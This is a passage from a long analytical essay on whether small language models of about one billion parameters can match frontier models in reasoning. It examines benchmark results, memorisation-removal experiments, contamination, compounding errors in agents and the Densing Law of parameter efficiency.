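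A table can't replace the rest of the network either. When the team divided a fixed number of idle parameters between experts and a table, the model performed best with 20 to 25% of them in the table. As the table's share grew beyond that, the model eventually became worse than one with no table.

The table doesn't need fast memory, because the text determines which entries the model will use, so a computer can fetch them in advance. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory slowed a model by less than 3%. Developers already use this method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in such tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines a Qwen model with a similar design. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's tables take up 196 GB, so they serve to hold more knowledge, not to make the model fit on a phone.

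### Whether Apple's on-device model is small

Apple already ships a model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, that stores 20 billion parameters in flash and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. Apple says it built the model in collaboration with Google. Flash is too slow to load different experts for every token, so the model chooses one set for the whole prompt and loads it beside other experts that are always active. It changes the selection only occasionally while it writes.

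*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) measured the model from the outside on a laptop. The weights in flash take up 4.95 GB, about 2 bits per parameter. Shortly after a long request, the system held 2.0 GiB in memory, including 0.7 GiB for separate safety models. An open model of the same class, built in the usual way, held about 15 GiB.

Apple's model is therefore small when measured by memory use, but it has 20 times as many total parameters as Karpathy's core. Which measure is better depends on what the inactive weights contain. A bank of weights that held only facts could reasonably count as storage, just as Wikipedia doesn't count toward the size of a model that searches it. But experts can also hold skills, and Apple hasn't shown that its experts hold only facts. If the model needs different experts for different kinds of reasoning, those experts should count toward its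 size.

In any case, the model doesn't show that a small model can reason well. Apple's published results for the setting with one billion active parameters concern speech. Listeners rated its voices 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the previous system, and preferred its dictation by 44.7% to 17.6%. Simon notes that Apple's developer guide lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as uses to avoid. He tested four models on 20 mathematics problems, and this one came last.

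### Removing memorisation from a trained model

The most direct test of whether reasoning and knowledge are separable is to damage one and see how the other changes. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

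A skill that many texts require tends to use the same combinations of weights each time, so disturbing one of them raises the average loss. Disturbing a combination used only to recite a single passage has almost no effect on the average. Merullo and colleagues estimated these effects from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the combinations with the smallest effects from parts of three layers.

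| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. The model could still apply rules and use text in its prompt, as a cognitive core would have to do after looking something up.

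The edit also raised the model's average loss on a varied collection of text by about 0.18 nats, close to the 0.20 gap between Chinchilla and the lowest loss the scaling law predicts for a one-billion-parameter model. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and texts, but it shows that loss can rise by about this much while scores on logic tests stay nearly the same.

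Surprisingly, the edit made the model worse at arithmetic. In one school problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums as if they were facts, or that exact calculation depends on weights that few other tasks use. A calculator would make up for this loss more easily than a search engine makes up for missing knowledge. Still, the loss shows that some abilities people think of as reasoning depend on the same sort of weights as memory.

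Scores on the logic tests may also overstate how much reasoning survived. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edit changed the model's answer to a true-or-false puzzle from wrong to right. But the edited model still evaluated "False or not True" as true in its working, and reached the right answer only because it then combined the parts incorrectly.

The experiment counts against Mowshowitz's version of the objection more than Goedecke's. It suggests that a trained model can lose many rare facts and still reason about the information it has, though the tests didn't require it to decide what to look up. Goedecke worries that a model needs concrete examples to learn to reason, and OLMo had already learned from all its examples before the edit. The edited model also still had 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that its remaining abilities would fit in one billion.

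Researchers could test both objections better by training two one-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary text and one on text without the obscure facts, and giving both the same search tool. They could then give the models problems like the patient's question, which don't mention the information that matters, and measure whether the model trained without the obscure facts more often failed to search for the information it needed.

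## How today's smallest models compare with the frontier

Released models combine many of the methods that the experiments above tested separately. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes one of the best in this size range, LFM3-1.7B, which the American company Liquid AI released on 27 October 2026. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 650 times as many as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. The last 3.5 trillion were better, more carefully chosen text with many examples of tool use. Post-training added 1.75 trillion tokens of worked examples, then reinforcement learning on subjects including mathematics and code.

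Liquid AI tested LFM3 alongside other open-weight models, including MiniCPM5-2B (about 2.5 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B (4.7 billion). The table below also includes scores for an earlier Liquid model with 1.2 billion parameters, taken from its model card, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the natural frontier model for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it just above GPT-6.2 Astra. Few of its published scores are on tests also used for small models, so most rows use an older model. The Gemini scores come from the VibeThinker-3B report. The Claude scores are Anthropic's own, taken from its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and from summaries by the software company Vellum (for version 5.1) and the magazine R&D World (2026, for version 5). CodingFleet,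 a review site, lists the GPQA Diamond scores of several leading models from mid-2026.

| Test (scores in %) | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | LFM3-1.7B | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | | | 49.3 | 96.0, Gemini 3 Pro |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | | 73.5 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 87.4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.4 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 92.5 | |
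| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 44.9 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 38.2 | |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | | 71.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.9 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.8 | 91 to 95, several models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | | 7.2 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 60.9, Fable 5.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | | 13.9 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 74.2, Fable 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | | 43.4 | 34.8 | 41.2 | 95.0, Fable 5 |
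| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | | 12.9 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 84.3, Fable 5 |

Each developer chose its own prompts, tools and time limits. For the coding tasks, Liquid AI ran every small model in a program called OpenCode, which may not suit them all equally. Liquid AI's earlier *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* reports a score of 48.4% for Qwen3.5-4B on IFBench, ten points higher than in the LFM3 announcement. Differences of a few points between small models therefore mean little, but many of the gaps between small models and the frontier are far larger.

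### Mathematics, short programs and tool calls

The smallest models come closest to the frontier on short problems with checkable answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, LFM3 makes about twice as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro. LFM3 solves only 31.7% of the harder LiveCodeBench Pro, so the gap on LiveCodeBench may be small partly because its questions are easier.

Liquid AI gives no mathematics scores for LFM3. The company's 1.2-billion-parameter model solves 88.0% of MATH-500 but only about a third of the AIME problems. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which has 5.1 billion parameters in total, solves 26.3% of the AIME problems. VibeThinker-1.5B reached 74.4% after training mostly for mathematics and code, so models of this size can score higher. But LFM3 is meant for a wider range of work, so it's a better guide to what a general-purpose small model can do.

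Frontier scores are missing for the tests of instruction following and tool calls, but LFM3's distance from a perfect score limits how far ahead a frontier model could be. The lead could be at most 3.3 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a particular format, and at most 27 points on IFBench. On two tests of tool use, BFCL and ToolSandbox, LFM3 does better than Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than five times its size. It scores ten points lower than that model on a third, MCP-Atlas, where neither reaches 50%.

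A model doesn't seem to need many parameters to follow a precise instruction or fill in a tool's arguments. A cognitive core must be able to do both, but neither task requires working out what information is missing.

### Science questions and the effect of search

Guessing earns 25% on GPQA Diamond. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then

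$$s = k + 0.25\,(1-k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

LFM3's score of 63.4% is equivalent to answering about 51% of the questions correctly without guessing, and a frontier score of 94% is equivalent to 92%. The figure for the 1.2-billion-parameter model is 17%. Liquid AI also makes a 350-million-parameter model, which scores 30.6%, equivalent to about 7%. These values are rough because real models can often rule out one or two options, but they show how much of a very small model's score can come from guessing.

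Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of the second reading of Karpathy's claim, because developers report scores on it with and without tools. If small models mainly lacked facts, search should help them catch up. Tools raise LFM3's score from 7.2% to 13.9% and Fable 5.1's from 60.9% to 65.0%, which narrows the gap between them by only about a twentieth, from 53.7 points to 51.1. Qwen3.5-4B scores slightly lower with tools than without.

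This comparison calls for caution because the two companies provided different tools and the exam includes specialist problems that no web page answers. LFM3 may also search badly. That kind of failure matters most for a cognitive core, but better training might fix it without adding parameters.

HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the exam, helps separate knowledge from reasoning because half of its 1,000 questions test each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A small model that reasoned as well as Opus but got every knowledge question wrong would still score 39%. LFM3 scores far below that on the original exam, even with tools. The comparison is rough, because the original has a different mix of questions and many "reasoning" questions also assume advanced training in a subject. Still, it's hard to explain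 LFM3's score of 14% by missing facts alone.

### Factual recall

The company Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software. A model's main score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer costs nothing. Liquid AI used the public subset of these questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Score |
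|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 86.4% | 0.5 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9.1% | 14.1% | 76.7% | −5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.7% | 72.8% | 11.5% | −57.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.2% | 41.2% | 45.7% | −28.0 |

LFM3 has the best score of the four models despite giving the fewest correct answers, because it has learned to decline questions rather than guess. A model that can look things up should do this. LFM3's predecessor, LFM2.5-2.6B, answered slightly more questions correctly but gave wrong answers about six times as often. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* also lists hallucination as a weakness of the 1.2-billion-parameter model. So training can greatly reduce hallucination, even though it hardly changes the number of facts a model stores.

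Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on a revised version of the full test in October 2026. Its percentage of correct answers can't be lower than its score, so it answered at least 48% of the questions correctly, about seven times LFM3's percentage. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models for correct answers.

The difference persists among much larger models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters had caught up with versions of GPT-5 on its general index, but they scored −42 and −45 on AA-Omniscience, against −10 for GPT-5. This agrees with Bojie Li's finding that newer models are hardly better at recalling rare facts unless they are also larger.

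### Long tasks and compounding errors

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix bugs in real open-source software, and tests check whether the fix works. LFM3 scores 43.4%, which is striking for a model that fits in about 1 GB at 4 bits per weight, but less than half of Fable 5's 95.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, LFM3 completes about one task in eight, while Fable 5 completes five in six.

Small differences in reliability can produce gaps of this size, because errors compound over an agent's steps as they do in a long chain of reasoning. With a probability $r$ of success at each step and no repairs, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is $r^n$. For 100 steps,

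$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

Two agents that get 99% and 99.9% of single steps right would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would finish 37% of 100-step tasks and the second 90%. On 500-step tasks, they would finish 0.7% and 61%.

The same formula can be used in reverse. If two agents take the same number of steps on every task, the ratio of their error rates per step is approximately

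$$\frac{\ln p_{\text{small}}}{\ln p_{\text{large}}}$$

where $p$ is each agent's share of finished tasks. The number of steps cancels out. For LFM3 and Fable 5, the ratio is $\ln 0.129 / \ln 0.843 \approx 12$ on Terminal-Bench and $\ln 0.434 / \ln 0.95 \approx 16$ on SWE-bench Verified. On this simple model, tasks five times as long as those in Terminal-Bench would reduce Fable 5's success rate to 43% and LFM3's to about one in 28,000.

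Real agents do repair mistakes, and this can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right. If the first agent fixes only half its errors, it finishes 61% of 100-step tasks.

The model also oversimplifies by treating all tasks as equally hard. LFM3 may fail some tasks at the outset because it lacks a necessary idea or fact, and complete others nearly every time. Claw-Eval, one of the tests Liquid AI used, also counts the tasks that a model completes in all three attempts. LFM3's average score is eight points above MiniCPM5-2B's (68.6 against 60.7), but its lead in tasks completed all three times is 17 points (51.4% against 34.6%). An average can hide a large difference in reliability, and anyone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours will care more about the second figure.

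Independent testers have seen much worse results from small models on long work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (August 2026) reported that small models rarely finished the long tasks in its main tests, so their scores were close to zero. Liquid's previous model, with 2.6 billion parameters, got 0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so LFM3's 12.9% is real progress, but frontier developers have moved on to harder tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in October. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%, though many of them are far larger than LFM3.

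### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, without copying any of the benchmark's questions. The developer may only want the model to be good at such tasks, but the score then becomes a poor guide to its performance on others. Small models can gain more from this training because they have less capacity to spare for subjects the benchmarks leave out.

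Training on similar tasks probably explains LFM3's large lead over other small models on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office tasks that involve several applications. On the public tasks, LFM3 scores 41.3%, Qwen3.5-9B 15.1% and Liquid's previous model 0.9%. Liquid AI tested these models together, so the gap can't come from different scoring rules. According to Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored only 31.4% in Anthropic's own tests. It isn't credible that LFM3, with 1.7 billion parameters, is better at office work in general than Fable 5.1. The two companies may have used different tasks or scoring rules, since Gemini 4 Argon scores 78% on Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark.

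Tests of instruction-following show something similar. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 77 to 85% on IFEval, depending on how strictly Google researchers marked it. Liquid's 350-million-parameter model now scores 77.0%, although it does little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. IFEval uses only about 25 types of instruction, and developers have had years to train for them. The Allen Institute for AI built IFBench from other types. Liquid's 350-million-parameter model scores 40.7% on IFBench, and Qwen3.5-4B falls from 92.5% on IFEval to 38.2%. IFBench is also harder, so the fall is not an exact measure of how much a model was tuned for IFEval. LFM3 falls less, to 73.0%, which could mean that it follows instructions more generally or that Liquid trained it on the newer types too.

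An independent ranking is less kind to LFM3 than Liquid's own. Across all the tests in its announcement, Liquid AI gives LFM3 an average of 49.4, ahead of Qwen3.5-9B at 47.2 and MiniCPM5-2B at 39.2. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* uses a general scale, the Progress Index, that combines results from many tests and allows for their difficulty:

| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
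|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 242 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 221 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 216 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, with reasoning | 2.3 billion | 177 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.7 billion | 171 |
| Exaone 4.0 1.2B, with reasoning | 1.3 billion | 171 |

MiniCPM5-2B scores slightly higher than LFM3 on the index, so LFM3's ten-point lead in Liquid AI's results depends on which tests the company chose. The index does confirm that LFM3 is much better than its larger predecessor.

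### Contamination and saturated tests

Contamination is a more direct problem. Most of the tests in the main table are public, and some have been online for years. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so training data that includes code can easily contain the official fixes. Liquid AI pre-trained LFM3 on more code from whole repositories than it used for its earlier models, and its announcement doesn't say whether it removed the benchmark's projects.

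It is unclear whether contamination helps small models more than large ones. Large models memorise more of the text that appears only once or twice in their training data, so a stray copy of a test on the web should help them more. But a few hundred questions would take up very little space even in a one-billion-parameter model, and repeated examples in post-training could teach them to a model of any size.

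Contamination can also distort the size of a gap without changing the order of the models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a measure of quality and used it to track the price of AI services. Leaving out the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it changed the estimated annual fall in prices by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6, because the distances between models had changed. Comparing small models with the frontier also depends on those distances, so a stable ranking doesn't rule out a distorted comparison.

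Saturation has a more predictable effect, which is to make the gap look smaller. If a frontier model scores 96% on a test, a small model that scores 90% is only six points behind, even if the frontier model can solve much harder problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MATH-500, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as legacy tests. These make up most of the tests that still have published scores for both small and large models.

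Keeping test questions private guards against contamination, although developers can still train for the general type of task. When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 5, which bases 60% of the index on private questions or withheld answers, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Inflated scores on public tests could explain the wider gap, but so could the greater difficulty of the new tests. Because the comparison is between open and closed models, it also provides little evidence about the effect of size. To measure score inflation in small models, testers would have to write new questions as difficult as those in an old public test, then compare how far scores drop for one-billion-parameter models and for frontier models.

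### An independent test on phones

The August benchmark from Artificial Analysis comes closest to measuring how small models perform in ordinary use. It covers 41 models that fit in 8 GB of memory, all compressed to 4 bits per weight or fewer. Artificial Analysis ran the ability tests, while Liquid AI, which sells some of the models, built and ran the speed tests.

Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* defines the overall score as the average of five tests: BFCL, IFBench, AA-Omniscience, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Each model has room for 16,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A second version of the score allows only what the phone can generate in one minute.

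| Model | Score with 16,000 tokens | Score with one minute | Seconds for a standard reply, iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | | 2.9 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 61 | 14 | over 25 |

A program with no useful abilities could get about 22 points on the overall score, only five fewer than the 230-million-parameter model. It would gain 10 points by declining every AA-Omniscience question, because half of that result depends on avoiding wrong answers. It would gain 6.7 by never calling a tool on BFCL, because a third of that score comes from tasks with no suitable tool. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would add another 5. MiniCPM5-1B, which is about the size Karpathy proposed, scores 23 points higher than such a program, and LFM2.5-2.6B scores 41 higher.

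Some of Liquid AI's published figures are close to the independent results. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 59% on IFBench in the independent test and 60.5% in the LFM3 announcement, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 79% and 80.4% on GPQA Diamond. (LFM3 came out two months after the benchmark's launch.) So the larger worry about published scores is which tests developers choose, rather than whether they report the results accurately.

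The one-minute results show how much small models depend on long reasoning. Nanbeige4.2-3B solves 96% of MATH-500 when it has enough time, but on the phone it writes only 14 tokens a second, or about 850 in a minute, so most of its attempts don't reach an answer within the limit. A frontier model in a data centre can finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner. Two models with equal scores on a mathematics test can therefore differ greatly in what they can answer within a short wait.

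### Comparison with the original GPT-4

Small models compare much better with GPT-4 as it was in March 2023. In the 2023 GPQA paper, GPT-4 got about 39% of the questions right. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking scores 37.9% on the Diamond subset, practically the same, and LFM3 scores 63.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking gets 85.6%, while OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 with five worked examples in the prompt.

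Many newer tests have no published score for the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o can stand in for it. The 1.2-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o's 74.6% on MATH-500 by 13 points. On SWE-bench Verified, LFM3 now scores 43.4%, compared with the 33.2% OpenAI measured for GPT-4o in August 2024 using the best agent software it tried. Contamination and improvements in agent software since then may account for some of that lead. The small models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not trained to do.

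The third reading of Karpathy's claim is therefore probably already true for short, checkable problems at 1.7 billion parameters, and close to true at one billion. Small models still appear to lag well behind in factual recall. On Bojie Li's questions about increasingly obscure facts, GPT-4 scored 68.6%, while his formula predicts about 28% for a model of LFM3's size. Broad judgement is harder to compare because hardly any 2023 tests of open-ended work are still in use.

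## The historical fall in parameters needed for a given score

A model about a thousandth of GPT-4's reported size can now match it on short problems. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University tried to turn falls of this kind into a general rule. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. If that continues, the number of parameters needed for a given score will halve about every three months.

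### How the Tsinghua team measured density

The team began by training a series of reference models, all with fewer than one billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the benchmark questions instead of on web text, which avoids some of the trouble with average loss. They then fitted

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is the Chinchilla formula without the constant $E$, presumably because a perfect model could predict the answer to an exam question almost exactly.

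The next step converts loss into a score. Very small models do little better than guessing on hard tests, so the team used larger models here, from its own MiniCPM-3 family. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve as the loss falls:

$$S = d + \frac{c}{1+e^{\gamma(L-\ell)}}$$

Here $d$ is roughly the score from guessing, $c$ is the difference between that and the highest possible score, $\ell$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $\gamma$ sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters correctly predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

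To rate a released model, the team ran the calculation backwards. The model's score gives an estimated loss, $\hat L$. The first formula then gives the size of the reference model that would have that loss after training on $D_0$ = one trillion tokens:

$$\hat N = \left(\frac{a}{\hat L - b/D_0^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

MiniCPM-3-4B has a density $\rho$ of about 3, so it scores about as well as a reference model with 12 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model a tenth of its size would score at least as well.

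Finally, the team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = A\,t + B$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.007, which gives a doubling time of $\ln 2/0.007$, or 99 days (about 3.3 months). The estimate used 29 open models and five benchmarks: MMLU, the reasoning puzzles of BBH, the competition problems of MATH, and two sets of short programming problems. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a longer version of the paper in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the longer version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

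The law describes base models, which have not been post-trained. Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models because post-training data can resemble the test questions. They also excluded long reasoning, and suggested that a future version of the law should compare computation per answer instead of parameters. The trend therefore does not include the large gains from VibeThinker's reasoning training.

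### When one billion parameters should be enough

Suppose a model with $N$ parameters has the highest density of its time. After $t$ months, the law says that a model with $N/2^{t/3.5}$ parameters can match it. Setting that equal to one billion gives

$$t = 3.5\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)$$

Going from one billion parameters to one trillion takes almost ten doublings, so a one-billion-parameter model would match the score of a one-trillion-parameter model after about 35 months. Each further tenfold increase in $N$ adds just under a year.

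| Model | Parameters | Released | Predicted match at one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | March 2023 | May 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | December 2024 | September 2026 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | August 2025 | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | January 2025 | October 2027 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | November 2029 |

If the law is right, these dates should be somewhat late, because large models are often less dense than the best small ones. Xiao and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 405B, which was among the strongest open models but not among the densest, because developers can seldom afford to train such a large network fully. If a model had only half the best density of its time, a one-billion-parameter model should match it 3.5 months sooner.

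### Testing the prediction on GPT-4

The predicted date for a one-billion-parameter model to match GPT-4's score has already passed. Even if GPT-4's reported size is wrong by a factor of two, that date moves by only 3.5 months.

By December 2024, two open models had overtaken the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The smaller one, Llama 3.3, had 70 billion parameters, whereas the law predicts that about 30 billion would have been enough to match GPT-4 by then. A fall from 1.8 trillion to 70 billion in 21 months means that the required size halved every 4.4 months. At that rate, one billion parameters would be enough in about March 2027, ten months later than the law predicts.

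The rate varies widely between tasks. Each row below compares a model with a later, smaller one that scored at least as well.

 For MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o again stands in for GPT-4, which makes the test harder for the small model.

| Task | Larger model | Smaller model | Months between them | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | VibeThinker-1.5B | 10 | 1.1 |
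| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-billion student | 22 | 2.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | GPT-4 | VibeThinker-1.5B | 32 | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | GPT-4 | LFM3-1.7B | 43 | 4.3 |
| Index of many benchmarks | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21 | 4.4 |
| Patel's overall judgement | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion | 29 | 4.5 |

The halving times are upper limits, because an earlier or smaller model may have matched the larger one too. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models also benefited from long reasoning and specialised training in mathematics.

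The law underestimated progress in mathematics, where small models passed GPT-4 more than a year before May 2026. Its predictions were about right for science questions and somewhat too optimistic for software repair and broad averages. Bojie Li found that recall of rare facts doesn't follow the law at all. There are too few scores from 2023 to calculate a rate for long, open-ended work.

To explain the law, Li writes that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU. That is a tenfold fall in about three years, but the law implies a fall of about 1,250-fold, to 56 million parameters. Li's example probably understates the fall, since models smaller than 7 billion may also match the older one. But a model with 56 million parameters would be a quarter of the size of LFM2.5-230M, which scored only five points more on the phone benchmark than a program with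 no useful abilities.

### Problems with the yardstick

A density of 3 for a model with 9 billion parameters means that it performs as well as a reference model with 27 billion would. Nobody trained that reference model, and it would be at least 27 times the size of any that the team used to fit the first formula. At that size, a small error in loss changes the effective size considerably. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model by 0.01 raises its effective size to about 35 billion.

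Another problem is that extra training text alone makes a model look denser, because the reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens. A reader commenting on LessWrong's post about the law pointed out that developers were already training models on 18 trillion. A reference model limited to one trillion has to be much larger to match them. The Chinchilla constants roughly imply that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have the same loss as one with 23 billion trained on one trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.9, without any improvement in text quality or network design.

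For a one-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives a density of at most 2.2, even with unlimited text. More text can therefore provide only a little over one of the ten doublings needed to match a trillion-parameter model. The rest would have to come from better text, designs and training methods. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the past rise in density to larger and better training sets, but they don't separate the effects of size and quality. Sturgeon and Chan, who checked Li's work, raise the related objection that the trend might simply come from developers using more and more computation on small models.

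The five benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes density hard to measure. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in loss. If guessing earns 25% and the best possible score is 100%, raising a score from 95% to 99% lowers the estimated loss about eight times as much as raising it from 62.5% to 66.5%. A few leaked or mislabelled questions could therefore change a strong model's density considerably. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many developers mix instruction data into pre-training, so even base models may have been trained on material that resembles the tests, but they leave that problem to future work.

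The trend line also looks more regular than the underlying data. The team fitted it only to models that were the densest of their time. The fit explained 91% of the variation in the first version, but a series of records can only rise, so it would often fit a rising line well even if the typical model improved slowly. The rate hasn't been constant either. On MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found a doubling time of about 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT and 3.1 months afterwards. They suggest that greater investment and more good open models caused the change, and both could slow down again.

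Sturgeon and Chan call the law "suspicious for many reasons", including the tiny reference models, uncontrolled differences between the models and statistical choices that exaggerate its significance. They make these points in a footnote and don't estimate how much the doubling time would change. The rates in the table above don't depend on reference models and still show a rapid fall, so the criticisms cast more doubt on the figure of 3.5 months than on the fall itself.

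### Whether the trend continues down to one billion

All of these dates assume that small models can become as dense as larger ones. According to Tsinghua University, the team's core hypothesis is that fully trained models made by the same process should have the same density at any size. The team's own results give some reason to doubt this. The team examined five models that developers had made from larger ones by pruning (removing the less important parts of a network), distillation or both. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. The other four, including Llama 3.2 1B, were less dense.

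Xiao and colleagues had expected the opposite, since pruning should remove the parts that store the least. They suspect that the developers trained the smaller models too little after compressing them. If so, longer training would solve the problem. A constant disadvantage would not matter much anyway, because a one-billion-parameter model with half the best density would reach each target only 3.5 months late. A disadvantage that grew as larger models improved would weaken the claim much more.

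Tests of knowledge provide some evidence of this. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) compares two generations of Alibaba's models on a benchmark called KINA. Each tenfold increase in size added about 7.6 points among the older Qwen3 models and about 14.8 among the newer Qwen3.5 models, so the larger models gained more from the new training. If density had risen equally at every size, each new model would score like an older one several times larger, and the points gained per tenfold increase would stay about the same. Differences in post-training may explain part of the change. The benefit of size weakened among the largest mixture-of-experts models, where going from 122 to 397 billion parameters added only 4.1 points.

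*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score that models of a given size can be expected to reach, allowing the effect of size to change over time. In the later part of its data, a model with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the hardest problems in MATH, but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that needs more knowledge. Larger models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro even after post-training.

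The 52% figure is unlikely to be a permanent ceiling. Qwen3.5-4B, with less than half as many parameters, scores 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, which also mixes knowledge with reasoning. But the contrast between the two tests is consistent with the halving times above. A single law for all benchmarks averages skills that small models acquire quickly with knowledge they acquire slowly, so the date it predicts for a one-billion-parameter model depends on which benchmarks it includes.

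### How frontier models shrank and then grew again

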